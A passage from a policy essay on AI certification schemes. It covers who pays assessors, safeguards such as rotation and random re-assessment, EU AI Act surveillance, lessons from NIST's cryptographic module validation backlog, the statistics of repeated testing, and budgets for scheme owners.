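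Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. (Two of them work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a stake in that idea.) But insurers have this incentive only for the losses they cover. An insurer that covers losses up to €10 million has little financial reason to investigate whether an accident would cost €20 million or €20 billion. Some insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, and an insurer that has excluded a risk will not pay anyone to assess it.

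Governments can fund independent assessors or do the testing themselves. Soder and Oueslati favour both, with grants and competitions to build up the market for assessors. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR, one of the best-known non-profit assessors, has between 21 and 50 employees. A government laboratory does not need a developer's money, but it still needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models unless the law gives it a right of access. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors who depend on such permission may soften their findings to keep it. Changing who pays will not solve this problem, so any of these arrangements also needs a guaranteed right of access.

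### A levy with numbers

Suppose 40 developers sell customer-service assistants, and a certification scheme would assess one system from each developer every year. The scheme would charge each developer 0.2% of its revenue from these products. The revenue figures are invented.

| Developer | Number | Revenue each | Levy each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4 | €400 million | €800,000 | €3,200,000 |
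| Medium | 10 | €50 million | €100,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Small | 26 | €5 million | €10,000 | €260,000 |
| **All** | **40** | | | **€4,460,000** |

Forty assessments cost €3,560,000 at €89,000 each, the price calculated earlier for the bank's assistant. Repeating part of the work on eight of them, at half the price each, costs another €356,000. If administration takes 10% of the pool, or €446,000, the scheme has €98,000 left for appeals.

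A small developer benefits from this arrangement because it pays €10,000, whereas buying its own assessment would cost 1.8% of its revenue. A large developer pays nine times the price of its own assessment and will ask why. One reason is that it gains the most if customers trust this kind of product, but it may not find that persuasive. If one large developer leaves, the pool can fund 33 assessments for the remaining 39 companies, and if all four leave, it can fund 11 for the remaining 36.

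A levy like this therefore has to be required by law, or by a buyer too important for any developer to refuse. The Gujarat experiment didn't test this, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves rather than asking the plants to contribute. A voluntary scheme would do better to charge each developer the price of its own assessment, perhaps with a discount for small firms, and keep the power to choose the assessor.

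### Safeguards, and how a buyer can check them

A scheme that cannot change who pays the assessor can still limit how payment affects the findings. The first safeguard is a fixed fee that the client pays in advance, whatever the result. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required payment up front, and Illinois bars result-dependent fees for its AI audits. The fee has to cover the work, and the scheme has to set a minimum amount of work, because an assessor on a fixed fee can increase its profit by doing less. A buyer should ask for the price list and the number of days spent on testing. If the price is too low to cover those days, the assessor probably skipped some of them.

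Rotation replaces the assessor after a set period. Gujarat had widespread false reporting despite a three-year limit, presumably because each plant could choose another lenient auditor when the limit expired. The scheme owner should therefore choose the successor. For a complicated AI company, a three-year term with a few weeks of overlap seems reasonable, since a new team will miss things while it learns. The same individuals may reappear under a new firm's name, so a buyer can check whether the assessors really changed by looking up who assessed the company in each of the past six years.

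The scheme owner should also publish every refusal, withdrawal and change of assessor, with a short reason, and applicants can agree to this in advance. Otherwise a developer that fails with one assessor can quietly try others until one passes it. Giving the reason matters because some developers will have left an assessor that was slow or incompetent. If a public register lists only valid certificates, the buyer can ask the developer for a signed list of every assessor it has approached in the past three years.

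A ban on consulting for clients keeps assessors from judging their own advice and from being lenient with a client that might buy more of it. The ban should cover the assessor's parent and sister companies, because otherwise they could do the consulting instead. Brundage and colleagues would also require disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. A buyer can ask how much the client paid the assessor's whole group last year, for all services, and what share of the assessor's income that was. If the assessor won't answer, the buyer has little reason to rely on its independence.

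Random re-assessment is the safeguard most likely to make the others work, because it raises the chance that someone discovers a bad certificate. The scheme owner picks, for example, one certificate in five and has a different assessor repeat part of the work on a stored copy of the system, with fresh questions. The first assessor should not know in advance which certificates the owner will pick. If it wrongly passes one system, there is a 20% chance that the certificate will be re-assessed, twice the chance that made leniency not worth the risk in the earlier example. If it wrongly passes five, the chance that at least one will be re-assessed is 67%. These figures assume that the second assessor finds the fault and that the scheme owner then acts on it. A buyer should therefore look for published figures on how many certificates the scheme re-assessed, how often the two assessors disagreed,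 and what happened to the assessors who were wrong. If a scheme reports hundreds of re-assessments and no disagreements, the re-assessments are probably not thorough.

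## Repeating the assessment as the system changes

Certification schemes repeat some checks, on fixed dates or after a change, because the maker may alter the product or stop following its procedures soon after certification.

### The usual cycles

Certificates for management systems run for three years. In the first audit, the auditor reads the documents to judge whether the company is ready, then checks whether staff follow the procedures. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers, requires a surveillance audit within 12 months of the certification decision and another in the following year. In surveillance audits, the auditor looks at the company's internal audits, complaints, corrections of earlier nonconformities and recent changes, but only samples the other procedures. In the third year, a recertification audit covers the whole system again and usually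 takes about two-thirds as long as the first audit.

Yearly visits are frequent enough for certifying a developer's procedures, which change slowly, but not for certifying the software itself, because the developer could release 50 versions between two visits.

Certifiers of products such as kettles can also inspect the factory, take samples from the production line or buy them in a shop. Shop samples are the hardest for the maker to prepare specially, but by then customers may already own faulty kettles. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers' quality systems at least once a year. They must also make an unannounced visit, of the kind that would have exposed the PIP fraud, at least once every five years.

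AI assessors can cheaply do the equivalent of the shop purchase by opening an ordinary customer account and running tests without telling the developer. They should spread the questions over several accounts and days, because the developer could easily recognise a burst of 700 questions about bank fees as a test.

### Surveillance and substantial modification under the AI Act

Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, the notified body must periodically audit the provider's quality management system and report on each audit. The provider must give it access to the premises where staff design, develop and test the system. During these audits, the notified body may run further tests on systems it has certified. The Act does not set an interval between audits, so the developer of the stadium software should agree on one in its contract.

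Jacobs and colleagues note that Annex VII largely mirrors Module H1, one of the EU's standard assessment procedures. But Annex VII does not mention unexpected visits, which Module H1 expressly allows. A notified body that wants to make such visits should put that in the contract too.

Between audits, the provider must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether it can approve the change with a supplement to the certificate or must carry out a new assessment. A substantial modification always requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alters the intended purpose.

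For example, if the developer starts selling the stadium software to shops to recognise shoplifters, its purpose has changed and it needs a new assessment. A new colour scheme for the operator's screen would not normally need one. A new face-comparison model is harder to classify, because nobody knows whether it affects compliance until someone tests it.

Developers that use internal control, such as the maker of the job-ranking software, decide for themselves whether a modification is substantial and, if so, repeat their own assessment. No outsider checks that decision unless an authority investigates. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, including a customer, takes over the provider's duties, so a hospital that wants to retrain the X-ray software on its own images should speak to the developer first.

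### Changes approved in advance

A planned change is not a substantial modification, so a provider can have some updates assessed before making them. Article 43 confirms this for systems that keep learning after sale, if the technical documentation describes the changes.

The United States has a more detailed version for medical devices. Since 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in their application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's guidance says the plan should contain a list of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

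A plan for the wrist X-ray software might allow the developer to retrain it once a year on images from new scanners. The developer could release the new version only if it met the original requirement on unseen images and did no more than two percentage points worse for any group of patients. The plan could not extend the software to children, because that would change the intended use. An assessor should refuse a plan that only commits the developer to "improve accuracy through retraining", since almost any change would fit it.

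### What happened with cryptographic modules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security have more than 30 years' experience of certifying products that keep changing. Together they run a programme that certifies cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data in products such as phones, routers and disks. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and government reviewers check the laboratory's report before they certify the module, which they call validation.

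Makers of cryptographic modules have a strong reason to take part because US federal agencies must treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. In April 2026 the programme had more than 1,000 active validations. Those under an older standard were due to move to a historical list after 21 September. Agencies can use modules on that list only in existing systems.

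A validation normally lasts five years, but it covers only the version that the laboratory tested. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* explains that a patched version is not validated, although the original still is. An agency may therefore have to choose between validated software with a known flaw and a patched version that is not validated, which NIST calls a dilemma.

The programme offers lighter procedures so that not every change requires a full test. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) lists twelve types of submission, and the table shows six of them with NIST's 2026 review fees. A regression test repeats earlier tests to check that a change has not broken anything.

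| Change | What the laboratory does | Review fee |
|---|---|---|
| New contact details or corrected grammar | Submits the corrected text | None |
| Code change that does not affect security | Confirms this and runs the affected tests | $2,500 |
| New operating environment | Retests the algorithms there and runs the full regression tests | $2,500 |
| Fix for a published vulnerability | Confirms that the maker changed nothing else; runs the affected tests and a set of regression tests | $2,500 |
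| Security changes below 30% | Runs the affected tests and the regression tests; checks the module against current guidance | $5,500 |
| New module or larger change | Tests everything | $16,000 to $19,000 |

The 30% limit applies separately to each category, such as algorithms, security services and self-tests. If a maker changes two of ten security services, the change is 20%. Such a count would be useless for AI, because retraining can alter every parameter of a model with little effect on its answers, while one new sentence in its standing instructions can change those answers greatly. An AI scheme has to classify changes by their purpose and by how the system behaves in tests.

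Even with the lighter procedures, the programme could not keep up with makers of cryptographic software, who release new versions every few weeks or months. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, from a consultancy that helps makers get validated, reports that reviewers began accepting modules under the current standard in 2022 but had validated only 19 by early 2024. Lawlor (2025) told a software conference that a typical validation at the lowest security level took about a year, although testing took only two to four months of that time. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, say the longest recent cases took two years and blame a shortage of staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents.

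Most of the delay came before the review. An Amazon module waited 329 days, then took 48 days to go from the start of the review to the final stage in June 2026, according to its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a website that archives the official lists. An Intel module waited 250 days and then took 91, according to its sec-certs entry.

From June 2024 the programme reduced its backlog partly by offering interim validations for modules that had been in the queue since before 2024. Reviewers check these modules less and rely more on the laboratory, and the validation lasts only two years unless the maker completes a further submission. NIST credits interim validations with greatly increasing its output, but they also postponed part of the work.

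The queue grew from 224 entries in August 2025 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2025) to 270 in July 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026), then fell to 181 by 30 November, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Of the 172 entries the list displays, 69 are under review and 65 are waiting for a laboratory to answer comments or resubmit documents. Only 13 are waiting for a review to start, nine of them since late October and four, all from SK hynix companies, since 2025. The software company SafeLogic announced a submission on 19 May (Archer, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, 2026). By 18 November the module had reached the stage at which reviewers and the laboratory settle comments.

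The review fee for a new module at the lowest security level has also risen, from $8,000 in October 2021 to $16,000 now. The laboratory and any consultants charge separately. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the total can easily exceed $200,000, a rough figure for a particular kind of product.

NIST has already automated the tests of individual encryption algorithms. Celi and colleagues describe the next step, a server that takes a laboratory's description of its module, lists the evidence required for that kind of module, and immediately reports anything missing. A person still has to check that the submission makes sense, for instance that a network switch hasn't been submitted as software. NIST was still installing these tools during 2026, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the shorter queue. They cover only first submissions, and NIST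 has left vulnerability fixes and other revalidations for later. An AI certifier would need automation most for this repeat work.

### Checks on a schedule, after a change and on every version

Brundage and colleagues propose checking the parts of a system that change faster more often. The table shows this idea applied to the bank's customer-service assistant.

| When | What the assessor checks | Who does most of the work |
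|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Responsibilities, staff training, complaints, how the bank decides on changes | An auditor, through interviews and records |
| After a new model, a new tool or a serious incident | Wrong answers, resistance to attacks, the cause of any incident | Specialists, with automated tests |
| Every version, and weekly | A short set of questions about fees; any change to the settings | A program, with a person to look into alarms |

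They also want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, the finding that the assistant quotes a wrong fee in fewer than 1% of its answers might depend on a named model version, a set of standing instructions and an up-to-date list of fees. If the bank replaces the model, this finding lapses, but the finding that the bank handles complaints properly remains valid, so the assessor has to repeat only part of the work.

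A condition is useful only if someone other than the certificate holder can check it. If the bank uses another company's model over the internet, even the bank may not notice when the model changes. Its contract with that company should therefore require a fixed, dated version and advance notice of any replacement.

An alarm from the weekly test should start an investigation, not an automatic suspension. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 41%.

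### Passing by luck after several attempts

Frequent testing also gives a poor system more chances to pass. If a system at the failure limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, it fails *k* independent attempts with a probability of 0.95ᵏ. Its chance of passing at least once is:

1 − 0.95ᵏ

| Attempts allowed | Chance that a system at the limit passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 19% |
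| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

A much worse system gains less from repeated attempts. An assistant that gets 2% of its answers wrong has only about a 2.4% chance of passing the earlier 299-question test for a 1% limit at least once in ten attempts. The problem mainly concerns borderline systems, whose developers are also the most likely to try again.

The scheme owner should record every attempt, including abandoned ones, and keep one count per product across all laboratories. If each version had its own count, a developer could make a trivial change and start again. It seems fair to restart the count when the developer replaces the underlying model, but a product with four borderline models in a year would then have up to a 19% chance of passing with at least one of them.

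Every attempt also needs fresh questions, so that the developer cannot pass merely by correcting its answers to the old ones.

Finally, the pass rule should become stricter with each attempt. The scheme can allow a 2.5% chance of a lucky pass on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, 0.625% on the third, and so on. However many attempts the developer makes, these chances never add up to more than 5%. With a 1% limit and two wrong answers allowed, the laboratory needs 720 unrelated questions for the first attempt, 810 for the second and 897 for the third. The extra questions add little work if a program marks the answers.

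Repeated testing can also fail good systems. An assistant that gets only 0.1% of its answers wrong has a 30% chance of passing the 299-question test four times in a row. With 720 questions and two errors allowed, it passes all four tests about 86% of the time. A scheme that retests often should therefore use a larger test that allows a few errors.

### A year with four model replacements

The calendar below follows the bank's assistant through the year after certification. The events and times are invented. An ordinary model replacement requires 720 new questions, marked by a program and checked by a person (two days), a short attack test (four days) and an independent review (one day).

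| Date | Event | Work | Days | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | First replacement, which the bank has tested before switching | Questions, short attack test, review | 7 | Valid |
| 14 June | Second replacement; the new model gets five answers wrong, and the bank corrects the fault and tries again | 720 questions (2), check of the correction (1), 810 new questions (2), short attack test (4), review (1) | 10 | Valid, because the old model stays in use |
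| 9 August | Third replacement; the supplier withdraws the old model without warning | Questions, short attack test, review | 7 | Suspended 9–20 August |
| 13 September | Yearly visit | Interviews, complaints, records of changes | 3 | Valid |
| 4 October | The bank has raised its fees, and the weekly test finds old ones in the answers | Investigation and repeat test (1), review (1) | 2 | Suspended 4–6 October |
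| 8 November | Fourth replacement, with a model from another supplier | Documents (3), questions (2), full attack test (20), review (2) | 27 | Valid, because the old model stays in use until the decision |
| All year | Automated weekly test | Half a day a month to examine the results | 6 | – |
| **Total** | | | **62** | **Suspended for 15 days** |

Keeping the certificate for a year took 62 working days, more than the 47 needed for the first assessment. At the day rates used earlier, the 62 days cost €106,000, compared with about €83,000 for the labour in the first assessment. Repeating the whole assessment after each replacement would have taken 188 days.

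The bank could save ten days by skipping the June model, if the supplier kept the March version available. A month's notice in August would have avoided the longer suspension, but not the seven days of testing. The October suspension happened because the bank's fees changed and the assistant's answers became wrong, so the assessor cannot look only at new models.

### Whether AI changes too fast for certificates

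Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, which is a serious objection to any certificate that lasts for years. The experience with encryption modules supports this objection. Reviewers fell far behind the makers, even though a module's algorithms have exact right answers and are therefore much easier to test than a chatbot.

Automated tests and a narrow scope can make repeated assessment quick enough. The laboratory needs only seven days of work to assess an ordinary replacement of the bank's model because it already has the questions, the test environment and a precise requirement. The bank can keep the old model running in the meantime.

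This reply is convincing for the bank's assistant only if the laboratory can start at once. If there is a three-month queue, the supplier might release another model before the laboratory has tested the last one. A scheme therefore needs to reserve assessors for repeat work and limit how many certificates it issues. Attack tests are also hard to automate fully, and a new model may have weaknesses that four days of work do not reveal. The reply fails for a general-purpose chatbot that changes every week, because the chatbot's uses are too varied to test.

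Strict rules on changes can also make a product less safe if the holder delays an urgent repair to keep its certificate. An AI scheme should let the holder install a security fix immediately and have it tested within, say, ten working days. Until then, the public register should show that the current version has not yet passed.

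## Running certification without volunteer auditors

Keeping the bank's certificate valid took 62 working days in a year. In some fields, volunteers do most of this kind of work, but a body that writes AI standards will probably have to pay people to do it, or license other organisations to do it and supervise them.

### What volunteers do where they exist

ABET, an American organisation, accredits degree programmes in engineering, computing and related subjects. Its accreditation resembles certification because outsiders check each programme against published criteria. According to ABET's *Program Evaluators*, more than 2,200 volunteers from industry, universities and government check 4,863 programmes at 950 institutions in 42 countries. The volunteers come from 35 professional societies with over 1.5 million members (ABET, 2024). The societies develop the criteria for their subjects and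 recruit the evaluators, and volunteers make every accreditation decision.

A new ABET evaluator does 12 to 20 hours of online training and a day and a half of practice on a simulated visit. After that, ABET's *What is Involved?* puts the work at six to nine days a year, including three days for the visit. ABET pays for travel. Evaluators must sign a conflict-of-interest statement every year, according to ABET's *Current Program Evaluators*. IISE, the society for industrial engineers, also requires applicants to show that their employer will let them take part in one evaluation a year (*Be an ABET Program Evaluator*).

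If all 2,200 volunteers gave seven days a year, their time would be worth about €21.6 million at the €1,400 day rate used earlier. The true figure is lower because some volunteers get no assignment in a given year, but a new standards body could not pay even a small part of it.

The College of American Pathologists makes inspecting other laboratories a condition of membership in its accreditation scheme. Its *Laboratory Accreditation Manual* (2023) requires each accredited medical laboratory to supply a trained team, if asked, at least once every two years to inspect a laboratory of similar size and scope. The College arranges the travel, and its bylaws protect volunteers from legal costs if someone sues them over work done in good faith.

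An inspector must have no close personal or business relationship with anyone at the laboratory, and must not have advised it or be likely to advise it. The laboratory can object to the team leader. But the College allows inspectors from competing laboratories, because it believes they will be objective.

The College of American Pathologists charges laboratories for accreditation even though it uses volunteer inspectors. Its *Annual Report 2025* records $66.8 million in accreditation fees from more than 8,400 laboratories, or about $8,000 each. The College also employs some full-time inspectors, who examine small laboratories with a limited range of tests.

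### Why AI may have no such pool

Peer inspection works best when there are many similar organisations. The College of American Pathologists (2026) reported in August 2026 that it had just over 8,500 accredited laboratories. With that many, it can usually find an inspector who does not compete with the laboratory being inspected. If only five companies develop the most capable AI models, an engineer who builds such models probably works for one of them and would see a direct rival's secrets when inspecting another. Excluding those engineers leaves mainly academics, some of whom receive research funding from the same companies, and professional AI assessors, who expect to be paid.

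The work also takes too much time for volunteers. If 40 companies each had an assistant like the bank's, keeping their certificates valid would take 2,480 days of work a year. If each volunteer gave seven days a year, that would require about 350 volunteers, all with scarce skills.

Volunteers could still review draft requirements or hear appeals. Peer inspection might also work for organisations that use AI, because hundreds of hospitals could run the same X-ray software. A radiologist from one hospital could check whether doctors at another read every image, as the certificate requires, but someone else would have to test the software.

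### Licensed private assessors

Companies that handle payment-card data have to protect it according to a standard from the PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body. The Council licenses private security firms to check that companies comply. Under the Council's *PCI SSC Programs Fee Schedule*, a firm pays $29,000 to qualify for the United States and $14,500 a year after that. Training costs $3,600 for each new assessor and $2,200 for each yearly renewal. A firm with five assessors pays $47,000 in its first year and $25,500 in later years. An advantage of charging assessors instead of certificate holders is that these fees don't depend on whether the firm's clients pass.

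The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements For Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) sets the rules for these firms. A firm must have a year's experience of security audits or have done three separate audits. Its assessors need professional certificates in both security and auditing, and must pass the Council's exams. Less experienced staff can assist under a mentor, who may supervise at most three of them.

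The Council can audit a firm at any time by reading its reports, working papers and quality manual. If the work is poor, it may offer the firm a correction programme called remediation. The firm's entry on the public list then turns red and reads "In Remediation". A firm that declines the offer loses its licence, and one that loses its licence over quality cannot reapply for two years.

This supervision has gaps. Clients choose and pay their assessors, and a firm may assess a client that uses security products the firm itself makes, as long as it discloses this in its report. A firm in remediation can normally keep assessing clients. An AI scheme should copy the audits and the red listing, but it should bar firms from assessing their own products and have a second assessor check every report from a firm in remediation.

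### Authorised test laboratories

The Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade association, makes the final certification decision itself. Under the Alliance's *Certification Process Overview* (2020), a manufacturer sends two samples to an authorised laboratory of its choice and may not change the product once testing begins. The laboratory reports to the manufacturer and the Alliance, and Alliance staff review the results and grant the certificate. The Alliance can also retrieve the tested samples to audit the laboratory's work.

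Manufacturers have to be members of the Wi-Fi Alliance. The main class of membership costs $25,000 a year, and small businesses can join at an introductory rate of $7,725, according to the Alliance's *What are membership dues?*. This favours large manufacturers, because a full member with ten new products a year pays $2,500 in dues per product, while one with a single new product pays $25,000. The laboratory charges separately for its tests.

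A manufacturer whose product fails may modify it and try again as often as necessary, and a certificate lasts for the life of the equipment as long as the manufacturer remains a member in good standing. These rules are tolerable for a router, which either exchanges data correctly with other equipment or does not. But a borderline AI system would eventually pass by luck if it had unlimited attempts.

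Products can carry the Wi-Fi certification logo without being tested by an outside laboratory. Nordic Semiconductor's *Wi-Fi certification paths*, from a chipmaker, describes a route for products based on an already qualified design, in which customers can run the tests in their own laboratories. Element's *Wi-Fi Alliance® Certification*, a testing company's sales page, states instead that only products tested independently at an authorised laboratory may carry the logo. An AI scheme that allows both in-house and independent testing should give each a different mark.

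### Accredited certifiers

The Forest Stewardship Council sets standards for responsible forestry, and independent companies issue the certificates. A separate organisation, Assurance Services International, accredits those companies and checks samples of their work, including in the forest. Forest owners pay the certifier, which also collects an annual fee for the Council. That fee depends on the area of forest, or on turnover for companies that process or trade in wood.

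The Council can therefore operate in many countries without employing auditors in each. But forest owners still choose and pay their certifiers, who may compete by being lenient, and an accreditor that sees only a sample of the work can miss this. The separation is also incomplete because the Council set up the accreditor. An AI scheme could avoid that problem by using national accreditation bodies. But certifiers would pay for accreditation in a new field only if they expected enough customers, so this model is a poor choice for a scheme that expects ten applicants.

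### Self-certification with a public test suite

The OpenID Foundation maintains technical standards that let people use one account to log in to many websites. A developer runs the Foundation's public tests on its own software and signs a declaration that the software conforms, and the Foundation publishes the declaration. The Foundation's *Self-Certification Fee Schedule* sets the basic price at $700 for members and $3,500 for others. Developers are assessing their own software (first-party assessment), so a scheme that uses this method should not call the result independent.

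According to the OpenID Foundation's *What is Self-Certification*, a developer that makes a false declaration risks its reputation and may be liable to people who relied on it. The Foundation publishes the test data behind every successful certification, so a customer with technical staff can look for problems. But certificates never expire, and customers have to check the date themselves.

Public tests work well for login software because a developer who knows the tests can pass them only by making the software follow the standard. If an AI scheme published its questions, a developer could train the model on the answers. An AI scheme should therefore restrict self-certification to requirements that have exact answers and can be tested without secret questions, such as whether the system records every change of model in the required format.

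Some customers want an outside check even for login software. Biometric Update's *OpenID to allow accredited labs to offer their conformance tests* reports demand from partners who think accredited laboratories will help them meet local regulations. The OpenID Foundation's *Leading organisations join OIDF independent conformance test program* (2026) named the first five participants in March. An AI standards body could likewise start with self-certification and add outside assessors once there is demand.

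### Setting up a scheme

A standards body that decides to certify can take the following steps in order. Most of the cost comes after the fourth step, so stopping by then is cheaper than stopping later.

1. Decide what the mark claims, in one sentence that a buyer can understand. "This bank's assistant quotes a wrong fee in fewer than 1% of its answers" is a claim that a laboratory can test. "This assistant is trustworthy" isn't. If the committee can't agree on the sentence, it should not start a scheme.
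2. Write the scheme rules. They should cover the test method, the number of attempts, changes to the system, the assessor's access, surveillance and the length of the certificate. They must also settle who makes the certification decision. If the scheme owner makes it, as the Wi-Fi Alliance does, it needs staff who can challenge a laboratory's report. If the assessors make it, the owner needs a way to overrule a bad decision.
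3. Protect the mark. In the United States and the EU, the owner can register it as a certification mark, a kind of trade mark for others to use under published rules. The owner may not sell the certified kind of product itself. A licence contract should require holders to show the certificate number and the version beside the mark, and to stop using the mark when the certificate ends.
4. Recruit at least two assessors. With only one, nobody can repeat its work, and the scheme stops if it leaves. Even an established scheme can run short, since Element describes itself as the only authorised Wi-Fi laboratory in North America. A new scheme can't charge what the payment-card council does. If an assessor expects five clients a year, a $29,000 entry fee adds $5,800 to the price of each certificate in the first year.
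5. Run a pilot in which both assessors test the same system without seeing each other's results. If they disagree, the requirement or the method needs more work. It is worth planting a known fault to see whether they find it. At about $100,000 per assessment (roughly the €89,000 calculated for the bank's assistant), testing one system twice costs $200,000. The OpenID Foundation charges nothing during its pilots, which it calls "testing the tests", and a developer that lends its system for an AI pilot should not have to pay either.
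6. Set the fees. Publish them, and charge for the application whatever the result. The price list should include retests, changes and yearly surveillance.
7. Check the assessors' work. The College of American Pathologists sends a staff inspector along on a small random sample of inspections. The inspector checks 20 requirements independently and compares the results with the volunteers'. An AI scheme can do the same with stored test answers, and should also repeat some attack tests, where assessors have the most room to cut corners.
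8. Handle complaints. Customers of the bank need an address to write to, and someone who took no part in the assessment should answer them by a fixed date. If several people report the same wrong fee, the scheme owner should order a test without waiting for the yearly visit. Assessors need a way to appeal as well. The PCI Security Standards Council gives firms 30 days to appeal after it revokes a licence.
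9. Withdraw certificates when the holder no longer meets the requirement, hides a serious fault or refuses a check. The public register should show the date and the reason. The rules should also explain what happens to an assessor's certificates if it loses its licence. The safest course is for another assessor to review them all, starting with the systems that could do the most harm.

### A scheme owner's budget

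The budget below is for a small scheme that leaves the testing to outside laboratories. The figures are assumptions, and the salaries include overheads.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Scheme manager | $130,000 |
| Technical lead, who reviews reports and maintains the tests | $150,000 |
| Lawyers, trade mark and insurance | $40,000 |
| New test questions | $30,000 |
| Public register and secure storage | $20,000 |
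| Complaints and appeals | $10,000 |
| Office and accounts | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$400,000** |

The owner has to pay these costs however many developers apply. With 40 certificates a year, each must bring in $10,000, and with 10, each must bring in $40,000. Checking the assessors costs extra. If the owner repeats half of the work on one certificate in five, each check costs $50,000, which adds $10,000 to the average certificate. The fee the owner needs is therefore:

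(*F* − *S*) / *n* + *c*

Here *F* is the fixed cost, *S* is income from grants or members, *n* is the number of certificates and *c* is the average cost of checks per certificate.

| Fee per certificate, before the assessor's price | 40 a year | 20 a year | 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs only | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Fixed costs and checks on assessors | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
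| The same, with a $200,000 yearly grant | $15,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| The same, with 30 members paying $5,000 each instead of the grant | $16,250 | $22,500 | $35,000 |
| A narrower scheme, with checks but no grant or members | $6,750 | $10,500 | $18,000 |

With ten certificates and no subsidy, the bank would pay $50,000 to the scheme owner and $100,000 to the laboratory. It might accept that for an assistant with millions of users, but a small software company probably would not.

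A grant lowers the fee most when there are few certificates, but at ten certificates a year, the fee would rise from $30,000 to $50,000 when the grant ends. A grant is therefore better spent on the one-time costs of the pilot and the first set of questions.

Members provide steadier income, but developers who pay dues will expect a say in the rules. It is better to recruit banks and hospitals that buy AI, or at least to give them as many votes as the developers. To attract members, the OpenID Foundation charges them a fifth of what others pay. According to its *OpenID Certification Program Expansion and Fee Update*, the programme needed its 2019 prices in order to become self-supporting. Even at the current non-member price of $3,500, it would take 115 certifications a year to raise $400,000.

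The narrower scheme in the table covers only wrong answers about fees, with no attack tests. It has a half-time manager and hires a specialist for 20 days a year, which brings the fixed costs down to $150,000. If the laboratory charges $30,000, a check on half of the work costs $15,000, or an average of $3,000 per certificate. The narrower scheme is the cheapest option at every volume in the table, and I expect most small bodies to be able to afford only this one. Its certificate must state that nobody tested whether the assistant can resist an attack.

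### The dangers of living on certificate fees

A scheme owner funded by fees from certificate holders gains from every pass. An owner with ten certificates loses a tenth of its fee income by withdrawing one, and an owner with 40 loses a fortieth, so small schemes have the strongest reason to overlook a fault. Charging the same fee whatever the result doesn't remove the incentive, because developers will avoid a scheme known for failing applicants. The person who decides on withdrawals should therefore not be responsible for the budget.

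An outside review of the scheme owner would help too. The College of American Pathologists needs approval from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the US agency that oversees medical laboratories, for its accreditation to count towards federal requirements. The College's *CAP Review and Forecast* (2026) describes the agency's current review of the College's status and checklist. A private AI scheme could pay an accreditation body or a university to review its files every three years and publish the findings.

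The other danger is that too few developers apply. Suppose an owner plans to cover its fixed costs by issuing 40 certificates at $10,000 each, but only 30 developers apply. It then needs $13,333 from each. If ten of them refuse to pay that, it needs $20,000 from each of the remaining 20, and some of them may leave too. If the scheme closes, nobody maintains the register, and the existing certificates lose most of their value.

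The older schemes have an advantage in attracting applicants because American laboratories can use the College's accreditation to meet federal rules, and card companies expect shops to follow the payment-card standard. A voluntary AI scheme has to find its own demand. Before hiring anyone, the owner should get a written promise from a large buyer, such as a hospital group, to ask for the certificate in its tenders. It should also hold a year's fixed costs in reserve and decide in advance the minimum number of applicants needed to keep the scheme open.

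### Choosing a model

A small body without such a buyer should publish its standard but not certify. It can still publish the test method and a model report, train assessors, and offer the standard to an existing scheme owner. It should forbid anyone from advertising a product as "certified" by it, and ask assessors who use the standard to put their own names on their reports.

The budgets in the table are rough judgements based on the figures above, and they exclude the assessors' own prices.

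| Situation | Owner's yearly budget | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten likely applicants, or no technical lead | Under $100,000 | Publish the standard and do not certify |
| Many applicants, exact tests, little harm from a mistake | $50,000 to $150,000 | Self-certification with public tests, clearly labelled |
| 10 to 40 applicants, one narrow use, moderate harm | $180,000 to $270,000 | Two or more authorised laboratories, with the owner making the decision |
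| At least 40 applicants, several uses, serious harm | $800,000 or more | Licensed assessors, with regular repeats of their work |
| Hundreds of applicants in several countries | $1 million or more | Accredited certifiers |
| Hundreds of similar users, such as hospitals | $400,000 or more | Peer inspection of how they use AI, with separate tests of the software |
| A handful of developers, possibly catastrophic harm | Under $100,000 | Publish the standard and leave assessment to a government laboratory or auditors required by law |

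## How certification of AI has worked so far

Most of the models above come from other fields, because few AI schemes have run long enough to leave a record. Useful criteria for judging those that have are whether firms took part, whether assessors found faults, whether the firms fixed them, and whether the people affected ended up better off. Researchers have studied New York City's law on hiring tools most closely.

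### What New York requires

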